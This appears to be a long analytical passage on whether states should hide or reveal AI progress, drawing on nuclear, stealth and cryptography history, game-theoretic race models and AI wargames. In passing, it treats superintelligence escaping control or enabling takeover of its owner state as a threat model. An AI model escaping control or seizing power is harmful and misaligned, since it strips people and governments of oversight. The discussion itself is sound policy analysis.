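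Brundage blames the speed of AI development. He says that developers under pressure cut corners, and points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that let them relax safeguards if competitors do. He also notes that by 2025 companies allowed days or weeks for outside testing, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Diplomacy also takes time. The nuclear powers spent years developing the ideas and agreements that made their rivalry more stable, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides respond to each other so quickly that they cause serious harm before people understand what is happening.

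A hypothetical calculation shows what separates them. The table assumes a constant yearly chance of a war through miscalculation or accident until AGI arrives.

| Path to AGI | Years | Risk per year | Risk over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and hidden | 20 | 3% | 46% |
| Fast and hidden, with no extra risk from haste | 10 | 3% | 26% |
| Fast and hidden, with haste doubling the risk | 10 | 6% | 46% |
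| Slow and visible | 20 | 1% | 18% |
| Fast and visible, with no extra risk from haste | 10 | 1% | 10% |

Kreps hopes for the outcome in the last row. But if haste doubles the yearly risk, halving the time does not reduce the total risk, and this is roughly what Brundage fears. In this example, visibility reduces the risk more than speed does, even on the slow path. Kreps's reasoning about ambiguity is therefore a stronger argument for openness than for haste. Brundage also wants more openness, through outside audits and checks on how developers use computing power, so the two agree that hidden progress is dangerous.

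A fast race may also make openness harder to achieve. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues ask whether competitive pressure will do this, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's study suggest that it can. Kreps concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by opening up alone, and suggests small, verifiable steps instead. On her fast and visible path, rivals would have to take those steps when each had the most to lose.

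### Who gains from concealment

A leading state has the most to lose if others learn its methods, so technical secrecy suits it. Hiding the size of its lead is riskier. If the lead is small, rivals may imagine a large one, and if it is large, they may detect signs of it and, with no reassurance about its purpose, consider attacking. A lagging state can gain from ambiguity for a while, particularly in a crisis too short for its rival to build anything. In a long competition, it has more reason to worry that the rival will respond to strength the lagging state doesn't have.

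With a narrow system like the launcher detector, an army mainly needs to hide details, such as the error rate in snow. A detector has no goals it might try to hide, so Kokotajlo's argument hardly applies to it, although outside testers could still find ordinary errors. Rivals who know a general model's overall level of ability can judge its owner's prospects in many fields at once. The owner therefore gains more by hiding that level, and rivals have more to fear when they can't see it. The model's faults could matter far beyond one battlefield, so the case for outside scrutiny is much stronger.

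The case for secrecy also depends on whom a state keeps uninformed. Hiding progress from a rival might delay its response, but if the rival's spies already know, hiding it from legislators does nothing to slow the rival. Allies may have to prepare for the effects of a new system, and they will resent learning about it from somebody else. A government could let a few outside scientists with security clearances examine a secret model, although Kokotajlo expects officials to admit very few, because each one might leak. Ten thousand researchers would find more faults than twenty, but a government should assume that a rival will soon learn anything shared with so many people.

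## Historical cases of states hiding or revealing new capabilities

Governments weighed secrecy against openness long before AI, and in a few cases historians know what a rival believed and what it did as a result. The atomic bomb is the best documented of these cases. Scientists began hiding their results on nuclear fission before any government asked them to.

### The atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet for nearly six years. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms. After chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, physicists wanted to know whether each split released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard feared a German bomb, so he asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish their measurements. Joliot-Curie published in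 March and April 1939, and before the end of April two groups of German scientists had written to officials in Berlin about the uses of uranium.

One refusal was enough to defeat Szilard's plan for voluntary secrecy, but the approach worked better from 1940, when American physicists agreed to send papers on uranium to a committee that advised journals whether to print them. At Szilard's urging, Fermi also withheld his finding that pure graphite slows neutrons in a reactor without absorbing many. In early 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg tested graphite that contained impurities and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on scarce heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies later sabotaged. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy hindered the Germans, because army officials knew that purer graphite might work but thought it too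 expensive.

The Americans knew very little about Germany's atomic bomb project and assumed the worst. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. German leaders decided against a full-scale attempt in 1942, because it would take too long to affect the war and would compete with arms factories for men and materials. The Americans were expanding their own project that year, and at its peak it took about 0.4% of national output. They learned that Germany was not making a full-scale attempt only in late 1944, when an intelligence team found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else stayed. Better intelligence in 1942 might have slowed the American project, but by 1944 the project no longer depended on fear of Germany.

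In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague reported in an American journal that uranium sometimes splits on its own, but nobody responded. In early 1942, Flerov looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh and found that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He could notice the gap only because they had published so much before. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet project. Stalin's government restarted uranium research that September, but Flerov's influence is uncertain because spies in London had already sent Moscow a British report on the bomb in autumn 1941.

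Spies then passed Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of them, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately delivered the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Soviet scientists that the FBI had not planted a false one. The design also undermined the Western Allies' attempt to buy up the world's best uranium ore, because the Soviet Union could make plutonium from poorer ore. Soviet engineers filled some of the remaining gaps with the Smyth Report, an official American history published five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, which they used as a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for new staff. Without spies, the Soviet Union would probably have needed only a few more years to build a bomb.

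The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before the bomb was ready, without explaining how it worked. This would have ended capability secrecy while keeping technical secrecy. Bohr expected Moscow to find out anyway, and hoped that an early disclosure would build enough trust for an agreement to control the weapon. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea in September 1944 and agreed to have Bohr investigated in case he leaked anything to the Russians. At Potsdam in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin, who already knew about the project, showed little interest.

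Bohr was right that Stalin would find out about the bomb. Telling him might not have prevented an arms race, since he would probably have wanted his own bomb whatever his allies said. But telling him would have done the Allies little harm, and by keeping quiet they gave him proof that they were hiding their most important weapon from him.

The Soviet Union then tested its own bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point recounts how British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive samples on paper filters, and how some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the result. Stalin's secrecy had kept American planners complacent for years, but the samples allowed Truman to announce the test in September, less than a month after it took place. Four months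 later he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

### The missile gap

In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its bomber strength. At the 1955 Aviation Day display, its air force flew its few M-4 bombers past in a way that made them look like many more (Mahnken, *Selective Disclosure*, 2020). American intelligence soon credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers, although Soviet factories only ever made 93 M-4s. The United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers.

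The same thing happened with intercontinental ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union tested one successfully in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later wrote that the US Air Force and the CIA had expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

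President Eisenhower had reason to doubt these forecasts because American U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large deployment. He could not say so in public without exposing the flights, so voters remained misinformed about Soviet strength, and John F. Kennedy was able to campaign on the "missile gap" in 1960.

Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had fewer intercontinental missiles than the United States. An intelligence estimate that September put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25. Ellsberg says there were only four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about 40. Khrushchev could have built many more since 1957 but had chosen not to.

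On 21 October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American forces could do as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. Khrushchev was pressing the West to leave Berlin, and Washington wanted both him and its nervous allies to know that his bluff had failed. Gilpatric did not mention the satellites that had supplied the evidence, so Moscow learned what Washington knew without being officially told how it knew.

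The announcement had drawbacks. It humiliated Khrushchev, coming during a Soviet party congress and four days after he had withdrawn his deadline for a settlement over Germany. Nine days later the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, but Khrushchev had announced that test before Gilpatric spoke, so it was not a reply. His 1962 decision to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba is easier to connect with the speech, because those missiles would have made up for some of the long-range ones he lacked.

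Khrushchev's bluff gave him several years of prestige for very little money, but it helped persuade the Americans to build a far larger missile force than his. By 1967 they had 1,054 intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine-launched missiles. The bluff explains only part of this expansion, because Kennedy's government approved much of it after learning how few missiles the Soviets had. By then the air force, its contractors and their supporters in Congress had planned for a large arsenal, and the new information was not enough to stop them.

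### GCHQ's unpublished cryptography

The British agency GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret for more than 20 years. Until the 1970s, people exchanging coded messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody might intercept. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that sharing a secret key was unnecessary in principle, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method.

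The secret method was simple, as an example with small numbers shows. The recipient multiplies two secret prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, along with an exponent, which here also happens to be 3. To send the number 4, anyone can cube it to get 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets back a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper needs the two primes to work out the 7. They are easy to find for 33 but practically impossible when the product has hundreds of digits.

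GCHQ told the US National Security Agency about its work on public-key cryptography, but told nobody outside government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea, and in 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a method almost identical to the one Clifford Cocks had devised at GCHQ. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997.

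There is little sign that GCHQ gained much from its lead of four to six years in public-key cryptography, partly because computers of the time ran the method too slowly. There is also no public evidence that Moscow knew about the work or reacted to it. Britain lost the credit, any patents and the chance to shape a technology that later protected most commerce on the internet. After 1977 the only secret left was that GCHQ had got there first. Hiding that may still have been useful, because a rival that learned how far ahead the agency's mathematicians had been might have wondered what else they had found.

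### Stealth aircraft

Soviet openness did much to help the United States develop stealth aircraft, which radar can hardly detect. In 1962 the Soviet authorities let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish a method for calculating how waves scatter from an object's edges. Engineers at Lockheed used it to design shapes that send very little radar energy back to its source. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret projects division, called it "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology", according to the National Security Archive.

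American secrecy about stealth changed several times.

| Period | What Washington acknowledged | What it hid |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–77 | Early design studies, which the press reported | Technical details |
| 1977–80 | Almost nothing | The programme's existence |
| 1980–88 | That the technology worked | Techniques, aircraft, budgets and dates |
| From November 1988 | The F-117 attack aircraft and the B-2 bomber | How they avoid detection, and how well |

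Moscow could have read about the idea of stealth aircraft in *Aviation Week* in June 1975, two years before the Pentagon tried to hide that its stealth programme existed. On 22 August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told reporters that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences couldn't successfully intercept. He explained that more people had learned about the programme as it grew, and that after several leaks a denial would no longer be credible (transcript in Air Force Magazine, *Pentagon News Conference*, 1980). His deputy William Perry then listed what would stay secret, including the techniques, how well each one worked, and the schedule.

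Brown denied that the stealth disclosure had anything to do with the coming election. The House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981) contradicted him. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure*, the congressmen thought Brown was trying to make the administration look good and had done "serious damage" to American security. Mahnken thinks politics was part of the reason for the disclosure, but adds that the F-117 would soon have needed a budget too large to hide.

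Later evidence suggests the disclosure of stealth technology did little damage. A 1985 intelligence estimate expected Soviet air defences to remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. After the F-117 entered service in 1983, the Soviet military raised its air defence budget by 8% a year, money it could not spend on offensive weapons. The F-117 was very effective in the Gulf War of 1991. Serbian forces did not shoot one down until 1999, after which they reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia.

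Secrecy was expensive. It added perhaps 10–15% to the cost of the B-2, and the air force built a new $200 million base in Nevada for the F-117. In 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger decided against using the F-117 in a raid on Libya because that would have revealed the aircraft. Members of Congress also suspected the Pentagon of using secrecy to protect the B-2 from scrutiny.

### When states reveal a secret capability

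In their article *Conceal or Reveal* (winter 2019–20), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long try to explain when a state reveals what they call a clandestine capability, one that depends on a weakness the enemy could repair if it knew about it. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a program that exploits a software flaw may be useless within a day.

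They expect the decision to depend on how quickly the rival could repair the weakness and whether the state has other ways to do the same job. The table gives their predictions, with examples from *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017).

| | Rival could respond quickly | Rival would respond slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **No other way to do the job** | Hide it, as with an alleged American program to disrupt Soviet command systems | Depends on the case |
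| **Other ways exist** | Depends on the case | Reveal it, as with radio intercepts that exposed Soviet lies about an airliner shot down in 1983 |

A state must also have something to gain from revealing a capability. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explains that a state at war will use what it has rather than reveal it. In a crisis, revealing a capability may make the rival back down, but unless the state secures a lasting concession, the rival can repair its weakness and return two years later. Long thinks revelation is most useful in peacetime, when it can change what a rival chooses to build.

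Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the US Navy could track them, which gave Washington unusually good warning of war. Officials kept the tracking secret because they thought Moscow could easily counter it. A spy ring led by the American sailor John Walker revealed it, and the Soviet Union built longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay near home under the protection of other forces. By the 1980s the US Navy had regained some of its ability to find them, and it believed that Soviet shipyards would struggle to make submarines much quieter. Admirals now spoke openly in Congress about hunting Soviet submarines. A former official told Green and Long that the admirals wanted Moscow to see the challenge as too great to overcome.

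The case fits the theory well, but it is the one Green and Long chose to study in depth. The missile gap fits less well. Washington revealed what its satellites had found, even though they were close to irreplaceable and Moscow could have responded by hiding its missiles better. It could do so because Gilpatric disclosed the conclusion and not the source. James Holmes of the US Naval War College similarly argues in *Article Review 145* (2020) that a state can often show what a weapon does while hiding how it works.

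In the 1980s, American officials apparently let Moscow see that stealth technology was real while feeding Soviet spies misleading details about it, according to Green and Long. By 1988 the CIA had found no Soviet system able to counter stealth.

A rival also has to believe what it is shown, and a demonstration can be false. In 1984 the United States announced that an interceptor had hit a missile in flight. Mahnken recounts that the test was part of an effort to deceive Moscow about American progress in missile defence. The organisers had planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, but the first three interceptors missed by too wide a margin. For the fourth test they used no explosives and made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find.

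Concealment also affects a state's own forces. In American war games, many players aren't cleared to know about the most secret weapons and have to assume they'll work, which one organiser called "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon may fail in battle if its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions.

### Applying the theory to AI

The missile-launcher detector fits Green and Long's definition fairly well, since it depends on the enemy's launchers looking different from other vehicles. An enemy that knew exactly how the detector identified launchers could respond within weeks by changing their covers or parking them among lorries. The army may have other ways to find launchers, such as radar satellites or spies, so the case falls in a cell of the table where the answer depends on circumstances. Perry's approach to stealth would suit this case, since the army could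 admit that the detector works and keep the details secret.

Whether even that much would bring a political gain depends on how the enemy reacts. It might decide that more launchers would be a waste of money, as American admirals hoped Moscow would about submarines. But if the launchers carry its nuclear weapons, it might fear losing them and plan to fire earlier in a crisis.

The theory has to be applied to each use of a general model separately. It supports hiding any particular software flaw the model finds, because the rival could fix it in days. But it supports revealing that the model is good at finding flaws, because the rival would need years to replace all its vulnerable software. Other uses, such as planning supplies or translating intercepted messages faster, mostly don't depend on a weakness the rival could quickly repair, so, as with the tank, the state loses little on the battlefield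 by revealing them.

A rival can also respond to a revealed capability by copying it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the risk that revealing a capability helps to spread the technology. This risk is probably more serious for general models than for submarine tracking, because many companies already have much of the knowledge and equipment needed to build a general model. But if rivals will match a model within months anyway, as developers of open models recently have on AISI's cyber tasks, keeping its overall level of capability secret quickly loses value. Mahnken recommends considering disclosure when a capability's usefulness is fading, since its owner can then gain some deterrence or make a rival spend money on countering it.

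Long's warning about crises applies strongly to AI. In the island dispute, State A might win by showing that its model can shut down State B's power grid. If A accepts a vague promise to negotiate, B can disconnect the grid from outside networks and reopen the dispute the following year. A would need a signed settlement, or at least control of the island, before B had time to disconnect the grid.

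### Limits of the historical comparison

These cases are too few to support a general rule about secrecy. They are also not independent of each other, because the United States and the Soviet Union are the main rivals in nearly all of them, and officials remembered earlier cases when they made decisions in later ones.

The surviving record is also biased, because historians can study a secret only after somebody leaks it, a rival discovers it or its owner reveals it. The US Air Force's experimental stealth aircraft Tacit Blue flew 135 times between 1982 and 1985, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1996. Other secrets have presumably never come out, so the record may make secrecy look less effective than it is. But governments also have reason to hide secret programmes that wasted money, so nobody can say how large the overall bias is.

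In the nuclear cases, outsiders eventually obtained physical evidence, such as satellite photographs of launch sites and fallout that aircraft caught on paper filters. The Modern War Institute article argues that no equivalent evidence will mark the arrival of superintelligence, and that even its makers may take time to recognise what they have. If so, a government could hide a breakthrough for longer than Stalin hid his test. Proving that it had not made one could also be much harder, so a mistaken belief like the missile gap might last longer.

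Stealing AI also differs from stealing nuclear secrets. The Soviet Union had the plutonium bomb design by 1945 but needed four more years to produce the material and build a bomb. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model at once, given enough chips. But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that if progress comes mostly from building larger systems, stolen ideas will help a rival less than the bomb design helped Moscow, because the rival will still need the computing power. Some expertise is also hard to steal, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying.

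Governments ran or paid for the secret programmes in these cases, but private companies build the leading AI models and need to impress customers and investors. Lockheed could stay silent about the F-117 for years because it had only one buyer. GCHQ's cryptography is the closest precedent, since outside researchers with no duty of secrecy found the same idea and published it. In AI, such outsiders are often ahead of the government. Harold Brown could decide what to say about stealth and when, but Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview itself, and a government that wanted to keep such a model secret would first have had to persuade or compel the company.

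## Models and games of a race in which progress is hidden

There are too few historical cases to isolate the effect of secrecy, because each case also differed in its leaders, weapons and luck. In a formal model, a researcher can change what the rivals know and keep everything else the same. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built such a model for AI in *Racing to the Precipice* and found, to their surprise, that the danger increases as the competing teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The model supports secrecy much less than this finding suggests.

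### A race in which safety slows a team down

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3, and a rival with capability 0.7 can beat it only by choosing a safety below 0.4.

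A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. They compare three conditions:

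- in a blind race, no team knows any capability, including its own
- in a private race, each team knows only its own capability
- in a public race, every team knows every capability.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to a blind race, because organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

### Two teams, worked through

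Suppose two teams each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the blind race, both teams choose the same safety, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A team gets *s* if it wins and (1 − *e*) × *s* if it loses, so winning instead of losing gains it *e* × *s*. But its system is also 0.01 less safe in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *e* × *s* is 1/2, so both teams choose a safety of 1/(2*e*), or 1 if that is smaller.

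In the private race, a team with capability *c* wins with probability *c*, the chance that its rival's capability is lower. A weak team seldom wins, so it has less to lose by making its system more dangerous. Balancing gain against cost in the same way gives a safety of *c*/(1 + *e*).

In the public race, the laggard can overtake the leader only if its safety is below the leader's by more than the leader's lead. The leader chooses the highest safety at which the laggard gains nothing by doing this, which is the lead divided by *e*, or 1 if that is smaller. With *e* at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4. The laggard could then win with a safety just under 0.2, but that is worth no more to it than letting the leader win, which is worth half of 0.4.

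The table applies these formulas to three pairs of teams with *e* at 0.5.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Winner's safety, blind race | Private race | Public race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Openness helps a strong team that is far ahead, because the team learns that it can take every precaution without losing the race. Two strong teams that are nearly level do much worse when they know how close they are.

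Averaging over all possible pairs gives the chance that the race ends without a disaster. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation for capabilities between 0 and 2, where the winner depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

| Range of capability | Enmity | Blind race | Private race | Public race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 (50%) | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 (100%) | 4/9 (44%) | 7/12 (58%) |
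| 0 to 2 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 2/3 (67%) | 7/12 (58%) |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 1 (100%) | 13/16 (81%) | 37/48 (77%) |

Two states that conceal their progress from each other are in a private race, because each still knows its own test results. They can't return to the blind race, which is always at least as safe as the others, so their choice is between a private race and a public one. Disclosure makes no difference in the first row, helps in the second and does some harm in the other two. The model's general warning about information therefore isn't by itself a reason for concealment.

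Armstrong and colleagues note that a public race can be safer than a private one when enmity is low and skill matters little. As skill matters more, both kinds of race become safer, but private races do so faster. This is because a private race is dangerous mainly when both teams are weak, while a public race is dangerous mainly when they are close in capability. Doubling the range of capability reduces the chance that both teams fall below a given level by about three-quarters, but reduces the chance that they are close by only about half.

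Enmity often matters more than information. If capabilities run from 0 to 2 and enmity is 0.5, concealment raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 77% to 81%. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. If the resulting distrust raised enmity to about 0.66, the advantage of concealment would disappear.

Extra competitors usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it in a private race where skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. With capabilities between 0 and 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

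### When luck matters

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, but research is less predictable than that. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning when 0.1 ahead | Chance of winning when 0.5 ahead |
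|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% |

Adding luck to the model changes how safe public races are relative to private ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the public race is then safer unless leads are highly decisive and enmity is high. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the private race becomes safer when *m* is 6. Blind races are still at least as safe as private ones.

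In a public race, evenly matched rivals cut corners on safety only because a small gain could win the race. As decisiveness falls, luck plays a larger part in the outcome and a small gain achieves less, so both sides quickly become more careful. In a private race, a state doesn't know whether its rival is close, so its choice of safety changes much more slowly as decisiveness falls.

Even where openness does harm, the harm may be small. As *m* grows without limit, this model approaches the original one. With the values in Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, the original formulas give a risk of disaster of about 49% whether the race is private or public.

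Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as the goal gets nearer, because researchers can then predict what more effort will achieve. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would have a bomb, and spending rose sharply. The Americans went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might ignite the atmosphere. That decision is a doubtful example of cutting corners, because Teller's colleagues had calculated that ignition was very unlikely.

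If this is right, states should be open early in a race and private near its end. That advice would be hard to follow, because a state that suddenly stopped publishing would reveal that it thought the end was near. Flerov inferred the existence of the American bomb project from missing physics papers. Nobody can measure how decisive the AI race is. If larger versions of existing models are enough to reach AGI, a lead in computing power could be very decisive, but if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, luck will matter more.

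Emery-Xu and colleagues also use past rivalries to illustrate the model, though these cases don't test it. They class the missile race of the 1950s as private and dangerous, and think it might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shared its true strength. But much of the American expansion came after the United States had learned what that strength was. Another of their cases is South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. South Africa was not competing with the superpowers to be first at anything, so the model's prediction about close rivals hardly applies to it.

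Two extensions of the basic model fit AI better than the model itself. In one, the loser can also cause a disaster, as seems likely when every company tests powerful systems before anyone has won. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because its own care protects it less. In the other, states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds less takes fewer precautions, and a more careful rival responds by reducing its own.

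*Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when a laggard uses a technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds off using the technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a bargain can sometimes enforce itself, but whether it works depends on the size of the gap between the rivals. Two states that hide their progress may miss a bargain that would suit both, because neither knows that the gap is the right size for it to work.

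### Bargaining with a rival of unknown strength

Unsafe technology causes the disasters in these models, but secrecy can also lead to war. Most formal work on that danger starts from a bargaining model that James Fearon published in 1995. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is normally a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon showed that rational governments may still fail to reach it, either because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or because one can't be trusted to keep a bargain once it grows stronger.

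In the dispute over the island worth 100, State B wrongly believed that the odds were even. Suppose instead that B is unsure whether State A has the planning system, which would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. War still costs each side 10, and B can make one final offer.

If B offers 70, A accepts whether or not it has the system, and B keeps 30. If B offers 40, A accepts only if it lacks the system, which leaves B with 60. If A has the system, it refuses and there is a war, from which B expects only 10. When B thinks A is as likely as not to have the system, the low offer is worth 35 on average, so B prefers it and accepts a 50% chance of war. B will take this gamble whenever it thinks the chance that A has the system is below 60%, even though it would rather have peace and has made no mistake.

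As before, A can't avoid the war just by claiming to have the system. If A lacks the system, though, it can gain from secrecy. When B thinks there is a 65% chance that A has the system, it offers 70 to be safe, and A gets 30 more than it would if B knew the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues' review of earlier models reports similar results. Andrew Kydd found that states that others consider weak tend to arm in secret to get better terms. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori found that states prefer to keep their capabilities secret even when this makes war more likely.

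A narrow system creates much less of this danger. Suppose A's secret is a launcher detector that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52%. B can avoid any risk of war by offering 42 instead of 40, a small concession. B offers 40 only if it thinks the chance that A has the detector is below about 9%. A general system might improve every part of an army, so a rival has to consider a much wider range of possible strengths. According to the studies that Emery-Xu and colleagues review, a wider range makes war more likely.

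Disclosure doesn't solve Fearon's other problem. Suppose both states know the odds are even today, but next year A will finish a system that gives it a 95% chance of winning. B would then lose more by fighting than by surrendering the whole island. It can expect 40 from fighting now, so it may attack unless A can make a believable promise not to use its advantage. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe studied a strong state watching a weaker one develop new weapons, with imperfect information about its progress. They found that how soon the weapons would be ready predicted preventive war better than the fact that the weaker state was developing them.

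Openness about a government's programme can therefore prevent a rival from overestimating it while it is far from finished, but when the programme is nearly finished, the rival learns from that openness how little time is left to attack.

### Whether the race is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute the idea that states must race to superintelligence whatever their rivals do. Those who favour a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman claim that these assumptions, which they accept for the sake of argument, make racing irrational. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. Progress fast enough to give a decisive advantage would also leave very little time to learn how to control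 the system, and whoever controlled it could take over the state that built it.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs in their illustration. The rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

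| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect and still good enough.

The conclusion depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is 2 in the table. If it were 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would not race before holding back itself. If it were 12, the state would always race, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are only illustrative, and governments may not agree with them. An official who thinks the control problem is nearly solved will put a much higher value on racing alone. A leader who expects to control the system personally may not count the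 concentration of power as a danger.

A rival's view of these dangers is therefore also private information, and it may matter more than the rival's progress. China's leaders could know exactly how capable America's best model was and still not know whether the American president feared losing control of the next one.

Mistrust can lead a state to race even when it fears losing control of what it builds. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that its superintelligence would escape control. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as an escape. It therefore builds the system, though it would have no reason to if it could see that China had no such project.

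Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a state could avoid a war by concealing its project, because the project would need too much energy, equipment and staff to hide. They add that a rival able to steal the research through espionage would keep up, so the leader would gain nothing from the race, while a rival unable to steal it would have more reason to attack. This reasoning applies to a very large project close to success. A government might find it much easier to hide a lead of a few months in ordinary AI development.

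### People playing the race

Games with human players can include things that are hard to put into equations, such as bribery, elections and bad judgement. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Each game usually had eight to twelve human players, whereas the players in Payne's crisis games were language models.

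Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its AI research effort among projects. It can keep either choice secret. All teams make their choices before they learn what the others chose, and a facilitator then decides the results, often with dice. The final goal is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

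Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Teams that did their research in secret often won or lost depending on whether they could keep hackers out. Many victims did not discover the theft until late in the game, when they found that their lead had gone. At that stage, one alliance often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, which gave the second an obvious way to catch up.

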